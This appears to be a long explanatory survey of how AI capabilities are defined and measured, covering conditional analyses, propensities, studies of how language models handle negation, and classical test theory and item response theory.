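To test for a capability under this analysis, the tester runs many examples under several sets of background conditions, discards the outputs that weren't attempts, and checks how often the rest are right. Reliable success under any one set of conditions is enough to say that the model has the capability. Suppose a model gets 200 sums, refuses or changes the subject on 50 of them, and answers 147 of the other 150 correctly. Its accuracy on all 200 is 73.5%, but it succeeds on 98% of its attempts.

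Harding and Sharadin warn against relying on this figure if very few attempts are left. Discarding outputs can also change the mix of examples. Suppose that 100 of the 200 sums required carrying, and that the 50 discarded outputs all came from those. The 98% then comes from a test with twice as many easy sums as hard ones, although the tester had put in equal numbers. A model that attempted only the sums it could do would look perfectly reliable. The tester would need to compare the discarded examples with the rest before drawing any conclusion.

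The same analysis affects how to compare models. HELM, a framework for evaluating language models, gives every model the same prompts, and its developers regard prompts as user behaviour. Harding and Sharadin would instead test each model under the conditions that suit it best, much as Firestone would for a chimpanzee. They reply that what a model can do is a different question from what its users can do with it. A search for the best prompt might select one that contains the answer, and the requirement that the model be trying is meant to exclude such prompts.

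A well-known objection to conditional analyses concerns systems that cannot try. Developers train models on people's preferences between outputs, partly to stop them producing hate speech. Harding and Sharadin think this training usually leaves the ability in place and makes the model try less often, since a little further training undoes it and some prompts get around it. But suppose the training were so effective that no prompt could make the model try. It might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, yet most people would say that it could no longer produce hate speech. A possible repair is to require that some action would typically result in X if the model tried it, and that this action is practically available, meaning that the model has a real probability of taking it.

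### Reliable success on which examples?

The conditional analysis doesn't refer to the shares of different items in a test. But "reliably" implies a range of cases, and a system's success rate over that range depends on how common each kind of case is. Suppose "reliably" means at least 90% of the time and both systems always try. System A scores 92.7% on a test where 95% of the negations are simple, so it counts as able to handle negation, but on the 90/10 mix it scores 89.4% and no longer does. It meets the threshold only when at least about 91% of the negations are simple. System B never meets it, because it gets only 85% even when every item is simple.

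A tester could instead require 90% on each kind of item separately. Then A counts as able to handle simple negation but not double negation, whatever the mix of items in the test. But this result depends on how the tester divides the items into kinds.

Harding and Sharadin accept this kind of dependence. If a model will mostly classify reviews of romantic comedies, they want the test to contain more of those reviews. They add that for anyone who plans to use the model differently, the same test is evidence only of a more specific ability. If Kevin worked for an auctioneer who sold only vases that Kevin had memorised, he would be able to detect forgeries at that auction without having the general ability to detect them.

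On this account, a tester who changes the mix of examples is testing a different ability. System A keeps its ability to handle negation as it occurs in the 95/5 texts, even while it fails on other texts. The ability is therefore a stable property of the system, but only in the sense that its score on a fixed distribution is stable.

Burden defines capabilities as latent factors in a system that cause differences in its test performance. He thinks this broadly corresponds to the conditional analysis, but the two treat the test distribution differently. Burden's definition doesn't refer to the proportions of easy and hard items in a test, so he can require the reported capability to stay the same when those proportions change.

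Burden's definition can also exclude the planted 57, because copying caused that success. But a good memory for published test questions is also a latent factor that causes differences in performance. To distinguish it from skill at addition, the tester needs evidence of *construct validity*, meaning that the test measures the property it claims to measure. Burden notes that science uses many unobserved constructs, such as gravity, and says that researchers have to justify using them by agreeing on what they mean and checking that they predict new results. Whether AI systems have properties that meet these conditions is a separate question.

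In *From Grind to Grasp*, Sunehag (2026) defines a capability as the targets that a system can reach within given limits on work and input. Work is the computation the system does, and input is the length of any extra instructions or hints it gets. This definition needs neither averages nor hidden causes. One example is a program that searches for a secret string of zeros and ones by testing candidates in order. If the string has 20 digits and is the last candidate on the list, the program needs 1,048,576 tests. Each correct digit that someone reveals halves the work, so with the first ten digits it needs only 1,024. The question of whether the program can find the string has no answer until someone sets the limits. With a limit of 5,000 tests, it can find the string if it is given at least the first eight digits.

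He also has a notion of reliability, but it concerns repeated attempts at one task. Suppose one version of a language model succeeds on 10% of its attempts and another on 40%, and a program can check each answer. The weaker version needs 22 attempts to have a 90% chance of at least one success, and the stronger one needs 5. The probability comes from randomness in the model's output, whereas Harding and Sharadin's reliability concerns success across different examples.

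This makes Sunehag's capabilities independent of the test mix. Adding a thousand hard tasks to a test doesn't change whether a system reached its target on an earlier task. But knowing which targets a system reached doesn't help much in predicting whether it would reach others. Sunehag notes that a comparison on a set of tests covers only the points listed there, so a system that matches another on all of them may still do worse elsewhere.

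Sunehag also counts a stored table of answers as a capability on the tasks it covers. He guards against answers planted in the input by limiting the input's length, which works well when answers are long. It works less well for an answer like 57, which takes only about six bits to write down. A limit tight enough to exclude it would leave no room for an ordinary prompt, so the tester would be better off changing the numbers and checking the output.

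### Where does the system end?

All of these accounts assign a capability to a system, so someone has to decide what the system includes. Harding and Sharadin identify a language model with its architecture and parameters (also called *weights*). These define a function that takes a list of tokens and gives a score to every possible next token. To generate text, developers must add a program that splits text into tokens and a procedure that uses the scores to choose the next token. Commercial products often have hidden instructions, content filters and tools as well. Harding and Sharadin count all of these additions as background conditions.

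They regard the choice as largely a matter of convention. Their one guiding principle is that it makes sense to treat a feature as part of the model if it stays fixed across all evaluations of that model. They also think that further training creates a new model, as do very complex additions, such as programs that chain together many calls to a model.

The boundary between a system and its background conditions matters when a model uses tools. Suppose a model can't multiply six-digit numbers but can send them to a calculator and copy out the result. If the calculator is a background condition, then the model reliably succeeds under some conditions. It also seems to be trying, because its answer changes with the numbers and not with the wording. On the conditional analysis, the weights can therefore multiply six-digit numbers, even though the calculator did the multiplying. It is more natural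 to say that the model with a calculator can multiply them, and that the model alone can use a calculator.

Sunehag makes the system's boundary an explicit part of every comparison. A language model often runs inside a controlling program that writes prompts, checks answers and controls retries. Writing and checking count towards the system's budget if the boundary includes the whole workflow, but a prompt from the controlling program is outside help if the boundary includes only the model. When people say that a model knows something, they sometimes mean the weights and sometimes the whole workflow, and Sunehag notes that whether it does can depend on which they mean.

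Harding and Sharadin give the example of a perfect content filter, which blocks a harmful output every time the model produces it. A chatbot made of the model and the filter lacks the harmful capability, but the model itself still has it. Someone deciding whether to offer the chatbot to the public can rely on the filter, but someone worried about thieves copying the weights can't, because the thieves would run the model without it.

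### Propensities

Evaluators often want to know how likely a model is to do something harmful, as well as whether it can. Harding and Sharadin suggest measuring and reporting a model's propensity to try. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* defines *propensities* more broadly as systematic tendencies to behave in particular ways, such as taking risks or answering questions beyond one's knowledge. Such tendencies can make a system fail at a task it is able to do. For example, a system that assigns staff to jobs may be able to find the best arrangement but miss it because it is biased against older workers.

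Unlike a capability, a propensity can be too strong for a task as well as too weak. Suppose a model has to choose between $10 for certain, an even chance of $30, and a 1% chance of $500. On average these are worth $10, $15 and $5, so the $30 gamble is best if the goal is to maximise average winnings. A very cautious model will take the $10 and a reckless one will go for the $500. A model will choose the $30 gamble only if its risk aversion is within an *ideal band*.

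The researchers express this as

$$P(\text{success}) = A \, \sigma\big(a(\theta - l)\big) \, \sigma\big(a(u - \theta)\big)$$

where $\theta$ is the strength of the propensity, and $l$ and $u$ are the lower and upper limits of the band. The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. It is close to 0 for large negative numbers, exactly ½ at zero, and close to 1 for large positive numbers. The chance of success is therefore low if $\theta$ is far below $l$ or far above $u$. The number $a$ sets how sharply success falls off at the limits, and $A$ scales the result so that success is certain in the middle of the band. If there is no upper limit, the last factor is always 1, and what remains is a standard model for capabilities.

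In the gambling example, the researchers set the band from −3 to 1 on their scale of risk aversion. With their adjustment for the width of the band and a basic slope of 1, the probability of success is 1 at −1, and about 0.90 at 0, 0.54 at 1 and 0.04 at 3.

Some items have much narrower bands than others. If a red pot contains $100 and a blue pot $101, a slight preference for red is enough to make a model choose wrongly, but if the blue pot contains $200, the preference must be far stronger. The share of wrong choices on a test of colour bias therefore depends on the amounts in the pots, so the researchers estimate the propensity separately from the bands.

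The researchers tested twelve language models with instructions that pushed them towards one extreme or the other, in seven steps. The measured propensities mostly moved as instructed, though some models barely responded to instructions about introversion. The researchers then tried to predict which items the models would get right on six existing benchmarks, using the ADeLe method's 18 demand ratings with or without ratings for three propensities. On benchmarks the predictor had not been trained on, adding propensities improved its ranking of successes above failures by an average of 0.019, on the scale used for the ADeLe results. Predictions improved for ten of the twelve models. When the predictor had been trained on other items from the same benchmarks, the gain was only 0.0015, which could easily be chance.

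Propensities added little on ordinary benchmarks. The researchers expect them to matter more in long tasks and social settings, but they haven't tested this. They did find that a prompt can easily shift a propensity, so the measured value describes the model together with its instructions. A company that tells its model to be more cautious may lower its score on some items and raise it on others without changing the weights.

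## What do tests of negation and double negation show?

The door example based on *Evaluation* treats simple and double negation as different kinds of item. But understanding "It is not true that the door is not locked" might only require applying simple negation twice. If so, a system that is good at simple negation should be nearly as good at double negation. To test whether double negation requires anything more, we first need to know what score to expect if it doesn't.

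### A baseline for double negation

Suppose a system handles each negation correctly with probability $p$, and that when it makes an error, it reads the sentence as if the "not" weren't there. Since two negations cancel, the system gets the right meaning if it handles both of them or misses both. If the errors are independent, the chance of this is

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

For $p = 0.96$, this is 0.9216 + 0.0016, or 92.3%.

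The errors may not be independent, because a confusing sentence could make a system miss both negations. When $p$ is high, this has little effect on the score. The system gets a double negation wrong only when it misses exactly one of the two negations, and if it misses each of them 4% of the time, that happens in at most 8% of sentences. So its score on double negations is between 92% and 100%, however its errors are related. For $p = 0.85$, independent errors give a score of 74.5%, and the lowest possible score is 70%.

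By this standard, the 30% that the invented System A gets on double negations is far too low to come from errors on simple negation, while System B's 70% is just within the possible range. System A must have trouble with something else. This could be nesting, where one negation applies to a clause that already contains another, or *scope*, the part of a sentence that a negation applies to. *ScoNe* (She, Bowman and colleagues, 2023) illustrates scope with one person who attended a talk and wasn't happy, and another who was happy but hadn't attended. Each description contains one negation, but it applies to the happiness in the first and to the attendance in the second. We can't tell from a low score on double negations whether the problem is nesting or scope.

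A high score can mislead too. If $p$ is zero, the formula gives 100%, because a system that ignores every "not" gets every double negation right. We can interpret a score on double negations only if we also know the score on simple negations.

### When two negatives do not cancel

The baseline also assumes that two negatives make a positive, which isn't always true in ordinary language. Someone who is "not unhappy" may be neither happy nor unhappy. In some dialects of English, "I didn't see nothing" means the speaker saw nothing, and the second negative reinforces the first. A test that marks every double negative as a positive will penalise a system for understanding such sentences.

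Even a few wrong labels can lower a score as an extra demand would. If one label in ten is wrong in a test with two possible answers, a system that gets 92.3% of double negations right will score about 84%. A tester who trusted the labels might conclude that the system struggles with nesting.

This problem came up in practice with CheckList, a method for testing language models that Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2020. CheckList tests negation as a separate, named capability instead of including it only in an overall accuracy figure. Some of the tests are small examples with known right answers. Others change an example in a way that shouldn't affect the answer, such as replacing one person's name with another, or in a way that should move the model's confidence in a particular direction.

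Khurana, Nalisnick and Fokkens (2021), in *How Emotionally Stable is ALBERT?*, adapted CheckList to film reviews. They trained ten copies of ALBERT, a small language model, to tell positive reviews from negative ones. The copies differed only in their random seed, the number that determines the random choices in training. All but one scored between 94% and 95% on ordinary reviews. But their error rates differed noticeably on negated positive sentences with neutral words in the middle, which would include "I can't say, after two hours in the cinema, that I enjoyed it."

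The researchers also tried averaging each model's parameters over several stages of training. For one copy, this raised accuracy on ordinary reviews from 94.2% to 94.6% but increased errors on both negation tests they relied on.

Khurana and colleagues also generated two more negation tests automatically, one by negating negative sentences and the other by adding negations to existing reviews. When they inspected the results, they found that some labels were wrong. A negated negative sentence can be neutral rather than positive, and adding a negation to a review doesn't always reverse its verdict. They left both tests out of their conclusions because some correct answers would have counted as failures to handle negation.

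### Slices that are too broad

Testers can pick out existing sentences that contain a negative word instead of writing new ones. Yang, Brower-Sinning and colleagues (2022), in *Capabilities for Better ML Engineering*, did this with Amazon product reviews. Their slice for negation contained every review with "not" or "n't". These reviews made up 51.6% of the data, so the slice was too similar to the whole dataset to provide much separate information. Their slice for phrases such as "would have" and "should have" contained only 3.6% of the reviews and was more informative.

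A long review can contain a "not" that has little to do with whether the customer liked the product. Suppose the verdict depends on a negation in only one in ten of the reviews in a "negation" slice. A model that gets all of these wrong and 95% of the others right will still score 85.5% on the slice.

Yang and colleagues describe negation as a general capability that includes more specific ones, such as double negation. They leave open how finely a tester should divide it. Their keyword slice mixes simple, double and irrelevant negations.

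### ScoNe: the same sentence with zero, one or two negations

ScoNe allows a much more direct comparison with the baseline. It uses *natural language inference*, a task where a system reads two sentences and decides whether the second must be true if the first is. If a cowboy fell off a horse, he didn't necessarily fall off a racehorse, but if he did not fall off a horse, he can't have fallen off a racehorse. In "There is no way that the cowboy did not fall off a horse", the two negations cancel, so again it doesn't follow that he fell off a racehorse.

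She and her colleagues made six versions of each of 1,202 examples. The versions contain up to two negations, some of which are irrelevant to the answer. For instance, a version may say that the cowboy did "not fear anything" until he fell off a horse, but the negation doesn't change the fact that he fell.

They then trained DeBERTa, another small language model, on several collections of inference examples, and gave the ScoNe questions to InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT. These systems are now outdated, but the pattern of their errors is still informative. The baseline in the table is the formula's result for each system's score on single negations.

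| System | One negation that matters | Baseline for two | Two negations that matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa, general inference data | 5.0% | 90.5% | 91.0% |
| The same plus Neg-NLI, with added negations | 37.0% | 53.4% | 70.4% |
| The same plus MED, with many negations | 99.5% | 99.0% | 58.9% |
| The same plus MoNLI, with at most one negation | 100% | 100% | 8.9% |
| The same plus MoNLI and ScoNe | 100% | 100% | 100% |
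| InstructGPT, best prompt | 69% | 57.2% | 89% |

The clearest case is DeBERTa trained on MoNLI. It got all the single-negation examples right and more than nine in ten of the double-negation examples wrong, so its errors can't come from an inability to handle one negation. Its training examples never contained two relevant negations, and it probably learned to reverse the answer once, whether it found one relevant negation or more. Adding ScoNe examples to the training fixed the problem, but we can't tell from the perfect scores afterwards whether the model now applied negation twice or had learned a separate rule for pairs.

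With general inference data alone, DeBERTa scored 91.0% on double negations, almost exactly the baseline, but got only 5% of single negations right. It was evidently ignoring nearly all of them, so its high score on double negations doesn't show that it could handle double negation.

The formula counts every error as a missed negation, although the systems also made errors on sentences without negation. This DeBERTa model got 18% of those sentences wrong. Small differences from the baseline therefore mean little, but the gap between 100% and 8.9% is much too large for such errors to explain.

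InstructGPT did better with two negations than with one, which would be strange if double negation were simply harder. The researchers compare it with an imaginary system that ignores negation, which would get four of the six versions right and fail the other two, because only those two contain exactly one relevant negation. InstructGPT did well on the same four versions and poorly on the same two.

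InstructGPT scored 82% overall. It averaged 96% on the four versions where a system can ignore negation and still answer correctly, but only 56% on the two where it can't, and guessing would give 50%. (The 56% uses the 43% in the researchers' table for one of the two versions. Their text gives 48%, which fits the overall score less well.) A tester who chose only double negations and decoys would have concluded that InstructGPT had mastered negation, while one who chose only single negations would have concluded that it had barely begun to learn it.

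She and colleagues also tried a more natural task, asking InstructGPT to finish short stories. In one, a boy who either was or wasn't a fan of maths learned that he had to take calculus. When a sensible ending depended on a single negation, the model's endings made sense 90% of the time without examples in the prompt and 100% with them. The researchers concluded that the model could reason about negation but struggled when the problem was posed as an inference question. However, they used only 74 sets of stories, and none tested double negation.

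### NeQA: why larger models did worse

In the early 2020s, larger language models usually did better than smaller ones, but they did worse on some questions with negation. In *Beyond Positive Scaling*, Zhang, Yasunaga and colleagues (2023) explained this using NeQA, a set of 1,718 negated questions with two possible answers each. They split the task into answering the original question and understanding that the negation reverses the answer.

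A formula much like the baseline shows how the two parts combine. Let $q$ be the chance that a model answers the original question correctly, and $u$ the chance that it switches to the other answer when the question contains a negation. If these are independent, its score on the negated questions is

$$qu + (1-q)(1-u)$$

In an invented example, a small model has $q = 0.6$ and $u = 0.1$, so it scores 42%. A medium model can answer more of the original questions, with $q = 0.8$, but it has the same $u$ and still misses most negations, so it scores 26%. A large model with both values at 0.9 scores 82%. The medium model does worst because it most often gives the correct answer to the original question when asked the negated one.

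Zhang and colleagues found that in two series of GPT-3 models, accuracy on the original questions rose fairly steadily with model size, while the ability to tell negated questions from the originals stayed low at first and then rose sharply. The sharp rise came at a smaller size when the prompt was better. With the simplest prompt, NeQA scores fell as models got larger in three of the four families tested. When the prompt included examples with step-by-step reasoning, scores rose with size in all four.

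The researchers identified 944 questions whose original versions larger models clearly answered better, and tested the models on 100 of them. This choice made the pattern easier to see, because missing the "not" makes larger models do worse only if they are better at the original questions. The selection is sensible for studying how the two parts interact, but it doesn't show how common falling scores are among negated questions in general.

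Some of the questions are also dubious. One is "Child does not want?", and the answer marked correct is "marriage" rather than "love". A model could interpret the negation correctly and still reasonably answer differently.

### Current models

More recent work has found that language models still have trouble with negation. *The Impact of Negated Text on Hallucination with Large Language Models* (2025) compares how well four small open models detect hallucinations, or made-up content, in text before and after it is negated. Their scores fell in 35 of 36 comparisons. On one dataset, Llama-3-8B's accuracy fell from 69% to 47%.

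Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, asked whether models that give wrong answers are ignoring the negation. They tested six open models on pairs of prompts such as "An animal that is an amphibian is a" and the same prompt with "not" added. For each pair they chose two possible next words, one right for each prompt, and checked which word the model gave a higher probability. The models were right on 92–97% of the prompts without negation but only 45–58% of those with it.

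That probably isn't guessing, although it looks like it. A model unaffected by "not" would keep ranking the same word higher, so it would get nearly all the negated prompts wrong. Zhou and colleagues also checked whether adding "not" made the right word more likely relative to the wrong one, and it did in 95–98% of pairs. Suppose a model assigns "frog" fifty times the probability of "mammal" without the negation and three times the probability with it. The model still chooses "frog", but the "not" has had a large effect.

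The researchers traced many of the errors to the models' later layers, where some components promote words that often occur with the negated one. Disabling the attention components there, which carry information between words, raised accuracy on negated prompts to 64–69%.

In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) tested eight models, including two commercial ones, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. They inserted "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means" into questions from six existing benchmarks to make questions like "What is not the capital of Spain?" When a model had answered the original question correctly, they checked whether it gave the same answer to the negated one. GPT-5.6 Luna did so 52% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 40% of the time. Across the eight models, the rate ranged from 37% to 71%.

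These are high rates for such capable models, but the questions are odd. Hardly anyone asks what is not the capital of Spain, and a model might answer as if the "not" were a typo. We would want to know how often people give the same answer without warning before judging how much of the repetition is a failure to understand negation. The result is good evidence about questions of this form, but much weaker evidence that the models would misread "The door is not locked".

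Two of the six benchmarks ask about pictures, for example what is not the colour of a shirt. GPT-5.6 Luna repeated its answer 39% and 43% of the time on these, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 26% and 31% of the time. Both models did better than on any of the four text benchmarks, perhaps because another colour is easy to name. Yoon and colleagues cite earlier studies in which models built on CLIP, a system that matches images with captions, had difficulty with negated descriptions, but that task is different from answering questions about pictures.

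The choice of items affects these results in several ways:

- The averages give each benchmark equal weight, although one supplied 840 of the 105,048 question pairs and another 37,426. Without the smallest benchmark, Claude Sonnet 5's average rate of repetition would fall from 40% to 35%.
- GPT-5.6 Luna repeated itself less often than the open model Qwen3.5-9B on one of the picture benchmarks (39% against 45%) but more often on the other (43% against 34%).
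- Each model faces the test only on questions it first answered correctly, so a model that knows more has to deal with negated questions that a weaker model skips.
- GPT-5.6 Luna also decided which questions were valid. It rejected 17% of them, mostly ones with "never", which can change a question by bringing in time. When three of the researchers checked a sample, their majority view of whether the negation covered the whole question matched the model's in 85% of cases.

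The two 2026 papers disagree about why models fail. Zhou and colleagues mainly blame separate shortcuts that override a working mechanism for negation, while Yoon and colleagues think the mechanism itself is often too weak. In the open model Gemma 3-12B, Yoon and colleagues found that the mechanism suppresses the original answer and promotes a default alternative, such as "Paris" for capitals. When they doubled the effect of the components involved, the model stopped repeating the original answer in about 41% of the cases where it had failed. Both explanations could be partly right, but they come from experiments on the internals of small open models and may not apply to GPT-5.6 Luna or Claude Sonnet 5.

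Both papers insert only one negation into each prompt, so their results can't show whether current models handle double negation as well as we would expect from the baseline.

Yoon and colleagues also tried to fix this weakness with further training. Ordinary fine-tuning on example answers seemed to work, since Gemma 3-12B changed its answer on 97% of negated questions from the benchmark used for training, up from 58%. But the model had learned to rely on a small set of stock answers. Fine-tuning raised the rate of changed answers from 53% to 95% on questions where its preferred stock answer differed from the original answer, but lowered the rate from 34% to 19% where the two were the same. If questions where they were the same made up more than about 73% of a test, the model would score lower than it did before fine-tuning.

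## How can ability be estimated from right and wrong answers?

InstructGPT's results on ScoNe would have looked excellent or poor depending on which sentences the tester picked. To predict how a system will do on other sentences, a tester has to separate how good the system is from how hard the tested sentences were. Psychologists have long had the same problem with exams, and AI researchers have borrowed two of their theories, classical test theory and item response theory. Only item response theory attempts to separate ability from difficulty, and psychologists developed it for that purpose, according to Stanford AIMS Lab's *AI Measurement Science*.

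### A true score belongs to one test

Classical test theory splits a score into two parts:

$$X = T + E$$

Here $X$ is the observed score, $T$ is the true score and $E$ is the error. Jo and Wilson explain that the theory assumes the error averages zero and is unrelated to the true score. If a system could take many equally hard versions of a test, the errors would cancel out and its average score would approach $T$.

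System A's true score is 89.4% on the 90/10 mix of negations and 63% on the half-and-half mix. If it gets 93 out of 100 on a test with the 90/10 mix, the error is +3.6 points. The theory offers no way to calculate one true score from the other, because its equation has no term for the items.

The theory is more useful for estimating how much of the variation in a set of scores is noise. *Reliability* is the share of the variance in observed scores that comes from differences in true scores. Suppose the true scores of a group of systems have a standard deviation of 10 points and the errors have a standard deviation of 3. The reliability is then 100/(100 + 9), or 92%. Reliability depends on the group as well as the test. If a group of very similar systems, whose true scores have a standard deviation of only 3 points, takes the same test, the reliability falls to 50%.

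EUROCONTROL, the European air-traffic organisation, uses both theories to check ELPAC, its English exam for aviation staff. It uses classical test theory to provide evidence that the scores are reliable, and a model from item response theory to find out whether candidates and questions fit on the same scale.

### The Rasch model

*Item response theory* (IRT) is a family of statistical models in which the chance of success depends on the ability of the test-taker and the properties of the item. EUROCONTROL uses Georg Rasch's model, which is one of the simplest. If a system has ability $\theta$ and an item has difficulty $b$, the chance of a right answer is

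$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - b)}}$$

When ability equals difficulty, the chance of a correct answer is 50%. It is 73% when ability is one unit above difficulty and 27% when ability is one unit below. The predictions depend only on the difference between ability and difficulty, so adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty would not change them. Researchers therefore have to choose where to put zero on the scale.

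A hypothetical system with $\theta = 1$ has an 88.1% chance of success on easy items with $b = -1$ and a 26.9% chance on hard items with $b = 2$. Its expected score is about 76% on a test where 80% of the items are easy and the rest are hard, but about 39% if only 20% are easy.

A tester who knows the difficulties can calculate ability from the success rate on either kind of item. The *odds* of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and in this model their natural logarithm, the *log-odds*, equals $\theta - b$. On the easy items the odds are 88.1 to 11.9, or about 7.4, which has a logarithm of 2. Adding the difficulty of −1 gives an ability of 1. On the hard items the odds are 26.9 to 73.1, or about 0.37, which has a logarithm of −1. Adding the difficulty of 2 again gives an ability of 1.

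For a mixed test, the tester finds the ability at which the statistical model's expected score equals the observed score. A score of 76% on the easier test and a score of 39% on the harder one both give an ability of 1. The estimate stays the same when the mix changes, as a capability should, but this was guaranteed here because the scores were calculated from the same model. With real systems, the tester also has to estimate the difficulties and check whether the answers fit the model.

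### Why the items drop out of a comparison

The chance of failure in the Rasch model is

$$1 - P = \frac{e^{-(\theta - b)}}{1 + e^{-(\theta - b)}}$$

Dividing $P$ by this leaves $e^{\theta - b}$, so the log-odds are $\theta - b$. For two systems that attempt the same item, the difference in log-odds is

$$\ln\frac{P_1}{1-P_1} - \ln\frac{P_2}{1-P_2} = (\theta_1 - b) - (\theta_2 - b) = \theta_1 - \theta_2$$

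The difficulty cancels, so every item gives the same difference. Percentages don't have this property, as a comparison between systems with abilities of 2 and 1 shows:

| | Easy items ($b = -1$) | Hard items ($b = 2$) |
|---|---|---|
| System with ability 2 | 95.3% | 50.0% |
| System with ability 1 | 88.1% | 26.9% |
| Gap in percentage points | 7.2 | 23.1 |
| Ratio of their odds | 2.72 | 2.72 |

A tester can compare the two systems without knowing any difficulties by looking only at items that exactly one of them got right. If the model holds, the stronger system will have gotten 73% of those items right, whether they are easy or hard. If the share differs a lot between the easy and hard halves of a test, the model doesn't fit.

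The Rasch model doesn't fit Systems A and B. A's odds of success are about four times B's on simple negation, but B's are more than five times A's on double negation. No pair of abilities can produce both results, whatever difficulties the tester assigns to the items. Results like these can show that the Rasch model is wrong, whereas a tester who reports only average accuracy has made no claim that they could contradict.

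### When items discriminate unequally

Many IRT models give each item a second property, its *discrimination* $a$, which is how sharply the chance of success rises with ability:

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}$$

The log-odds are now $a(\theta - b)$, and the difference between two systems is $a(\theta_1 - \theta_2)$. The difficulty $b$ still cancels, but the discrimination $a$ doesn't. For the systems with abilities 2 and 1, the ratio of the odds is about 1.6 on items with $a = 0.5$ and 7.4 on items with $a = 2$. The gap in log-odds is four times as large on the items with $a = 2$, although the systems are the same.

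Unequal discrimination also means that which item is harder can depend on the system's ability. Suppose one item has $b = 0$ and $a = 2$, and another has $b = 0.5$ and $a = 0.5$. A system with ability 1 gets the first right 88% of the time and the second 56%, so the second is harder for it. The order reverses for a system with ability −1, which gets the first right 12% of the time and the second 32%. These two items violate Rasch's requirement that comparisons between items not depend on who took the test.

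In this model, the ability $\theta$ is still a property of the system, and a tester who knows each item's discrimination can estimate $\theta$ from any set of items. But the number of right answers is no longer enough, because the estimate gives more weight to success on highly discriminating items. Two systems that both get 60 out of 100 can therefore receive different ability estimates. If the tester uses the wrong discriminations, the weights will also be wrong.

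### The same ability, but not the same precision

Easy and hard items lead to the same ability in the Rasch model, but they don't measure it equally well. In statistics, the *information* from one item is $P(1-P)$, which is greatest when the system has an even chance of success. The standard error of the estimate, its typical size of error, is roughly one divided by the square root of the total information. For a system with ability 1 and a test of 100 items, this gives:

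| Difficulty of all 100 items | Expected score | Information per item | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| −1 | 88.1% | 0.105 | 0.31 |
| −4 | 99.3% | 0.0066 | 1.2 |

The tester would need nearly 3,800 of the easiest items to learn as much as from 100 items of difficulty 1. If the tester used only 100 of the easiest items, the system would get them all right about half the time. The odds and the estimated ability would then be infinite, and the tester could conclude only that the ability is well above −4. Items that are far too hard cause the same problem in the other direction.

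These calculations assume that the answers are independent once we know the system's ability. Answers to a hundred near-copies of one sentence would not be, so they would give the tester much less information than the table shows.

*A benchmark is a sensor*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the resulting trade-off in building a benchmark of 1,000 questions. If all the questions are about equally hard, the benchmark is good at separating systems, but only within a narrow range of ability. If the questions vary in difficulty, the benchmark covers a wider range, but its results are noisier because there are fewer questions at each level.

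An *adaptive test* avoids this problem by choosing items for each system. In the version that Jo and Wilson use, a program repeatedly picks the unused item with the most information at the current estimate of ability, gives it to the system and updates the estimate. When items differ in discrimination, an item's information is $a^2P(1-P)$, so the program tends to pick sharply discriminating items whose difficulty is close to the system's estimated ability. Two systems may answer few of the same items, so comparing their raw scores will mean little, but their estimated abilities are comparable if the model is right.

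### Four theories applied to the same answers

Jo and Wilson tested how much the choice of theory matters. They gave eight tasks to seven small open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. Four tasks were simple exercises with words, such as choosing which of two words has more letters. The other four asked models to judge causes, recommend films, recognise invalid arguments and spot sarcasm. The researchers used about 20 wordings of each question so that the results wouldn't depend on one phrasing.

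Jo and Wilson then analysed the answers in four ways. They used classical test theory to calculate each model's average accuracy on each task, and IRT to estimate its ability. They used a cognitive diagnostic model to estimate skills that several tasks share, assuming that a correct answer to an item requires all the skills the item involves. In this model, they treated mastery of a skill as a matter of degree rather than yes or no. The fourth method, a Bayesian network skill model, also allows some skills to depend on others.

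Accuracy and IRT ability mostly ranked the models in the same order. But one Qwen model was equally accurate on sarcasm and on a task that asked whether any of five words belongs to a category, yet its IRT ability was lower on sarcasm. Jo and Wilson explain that the category questions were harder, so the same accuracy indicated more ability. (They call the model Qwen-3.5B, though the Qwen models they list have 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters.)

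"Harder" here means harder for these seven models, because Jo and Wilson estimated the difficulties from the models' own answers. Most people would find it easier to say whether a list contains an animal than to recognise sarcasm. A different group of models might also have done worse on the sarcasm questions, which could have reversed the result for the Qwen model.

IRT also separated some models that average accuracy couldn't, and the adaptive test did so with fewer questions. However, the adaptive test can be used only after enough answers have been collected to estimate each item's difficulty and discrimination, so it mainly reduces the number of questions needed for models tested later.

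The two theories based on skills gave different estimates of social reasoning. The cognitive diagnostic model treats social reasoning as the skill behind film recommendations, so it has to attribute poor recommendations to poor social reasoning. The Bayesian network adds another skill, world knowledge, that affects film recommendations and causal judgements. The AI models tested did badly on those two tasks and comparatively well on sarcasm, which also requires social reasoning. The Bayesian network can attribute many of the errors to a lack of world knowledge, so its estimates of social reasoning are markedly higher.

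Suppose a model answers 80% of sarcasm questions and 40% of film recommendation questions correctly. If both tasks require only social reasoning and are equally hard, the best single estimate of that skill is about 60%. If film recommendations also require world knowledge, and the model must succeed at both parts, then 80% for social reasoning and 50% for world knowledge explain the results exactly, since 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. More questions of the same two kinds wouldn't show which explanation is right, so the tester would need a task that requires world knowledge without social reasoning.

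Jo and Wilson recommend repeating an analysis under other plausible theories and reporting where the conclusions differ. On their own data, changing the theory would alter the estimated level of social reasoning but mostly preserve the order of the models.

### Learning the difficulties from who fails

In ordinary IRT, researchers estimate an item's difficulty from who answers it correctly rather than from the item itself, usually together with the abilities. Burden, Voudouris and colleagues (2023), in *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation*, call such methods "populational". They note that a system's estimated ability may change when researchers add other systems, which is awkward in AI, where new systems arrive all the time. Their own method estimates one system's capabilities from its own results and the demands of the tasks.

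Some of these changes are harmless. Jo and Wilson fix the scale by assuming that abilities average zero and have a standard deviation of one. If they added a very strong eighth model, the estimates for the other seven would move down and closer together, as temperatures do when we convert them from Fahrenheit to Celsius, but the seven would still compare with each other as before.

If the Rasch model fits perfectly, the same items are hard for all systems, so adding systems only makes the difficulty estimates more precise. Adding systems causes problems when different items are hard for different groups of systems.

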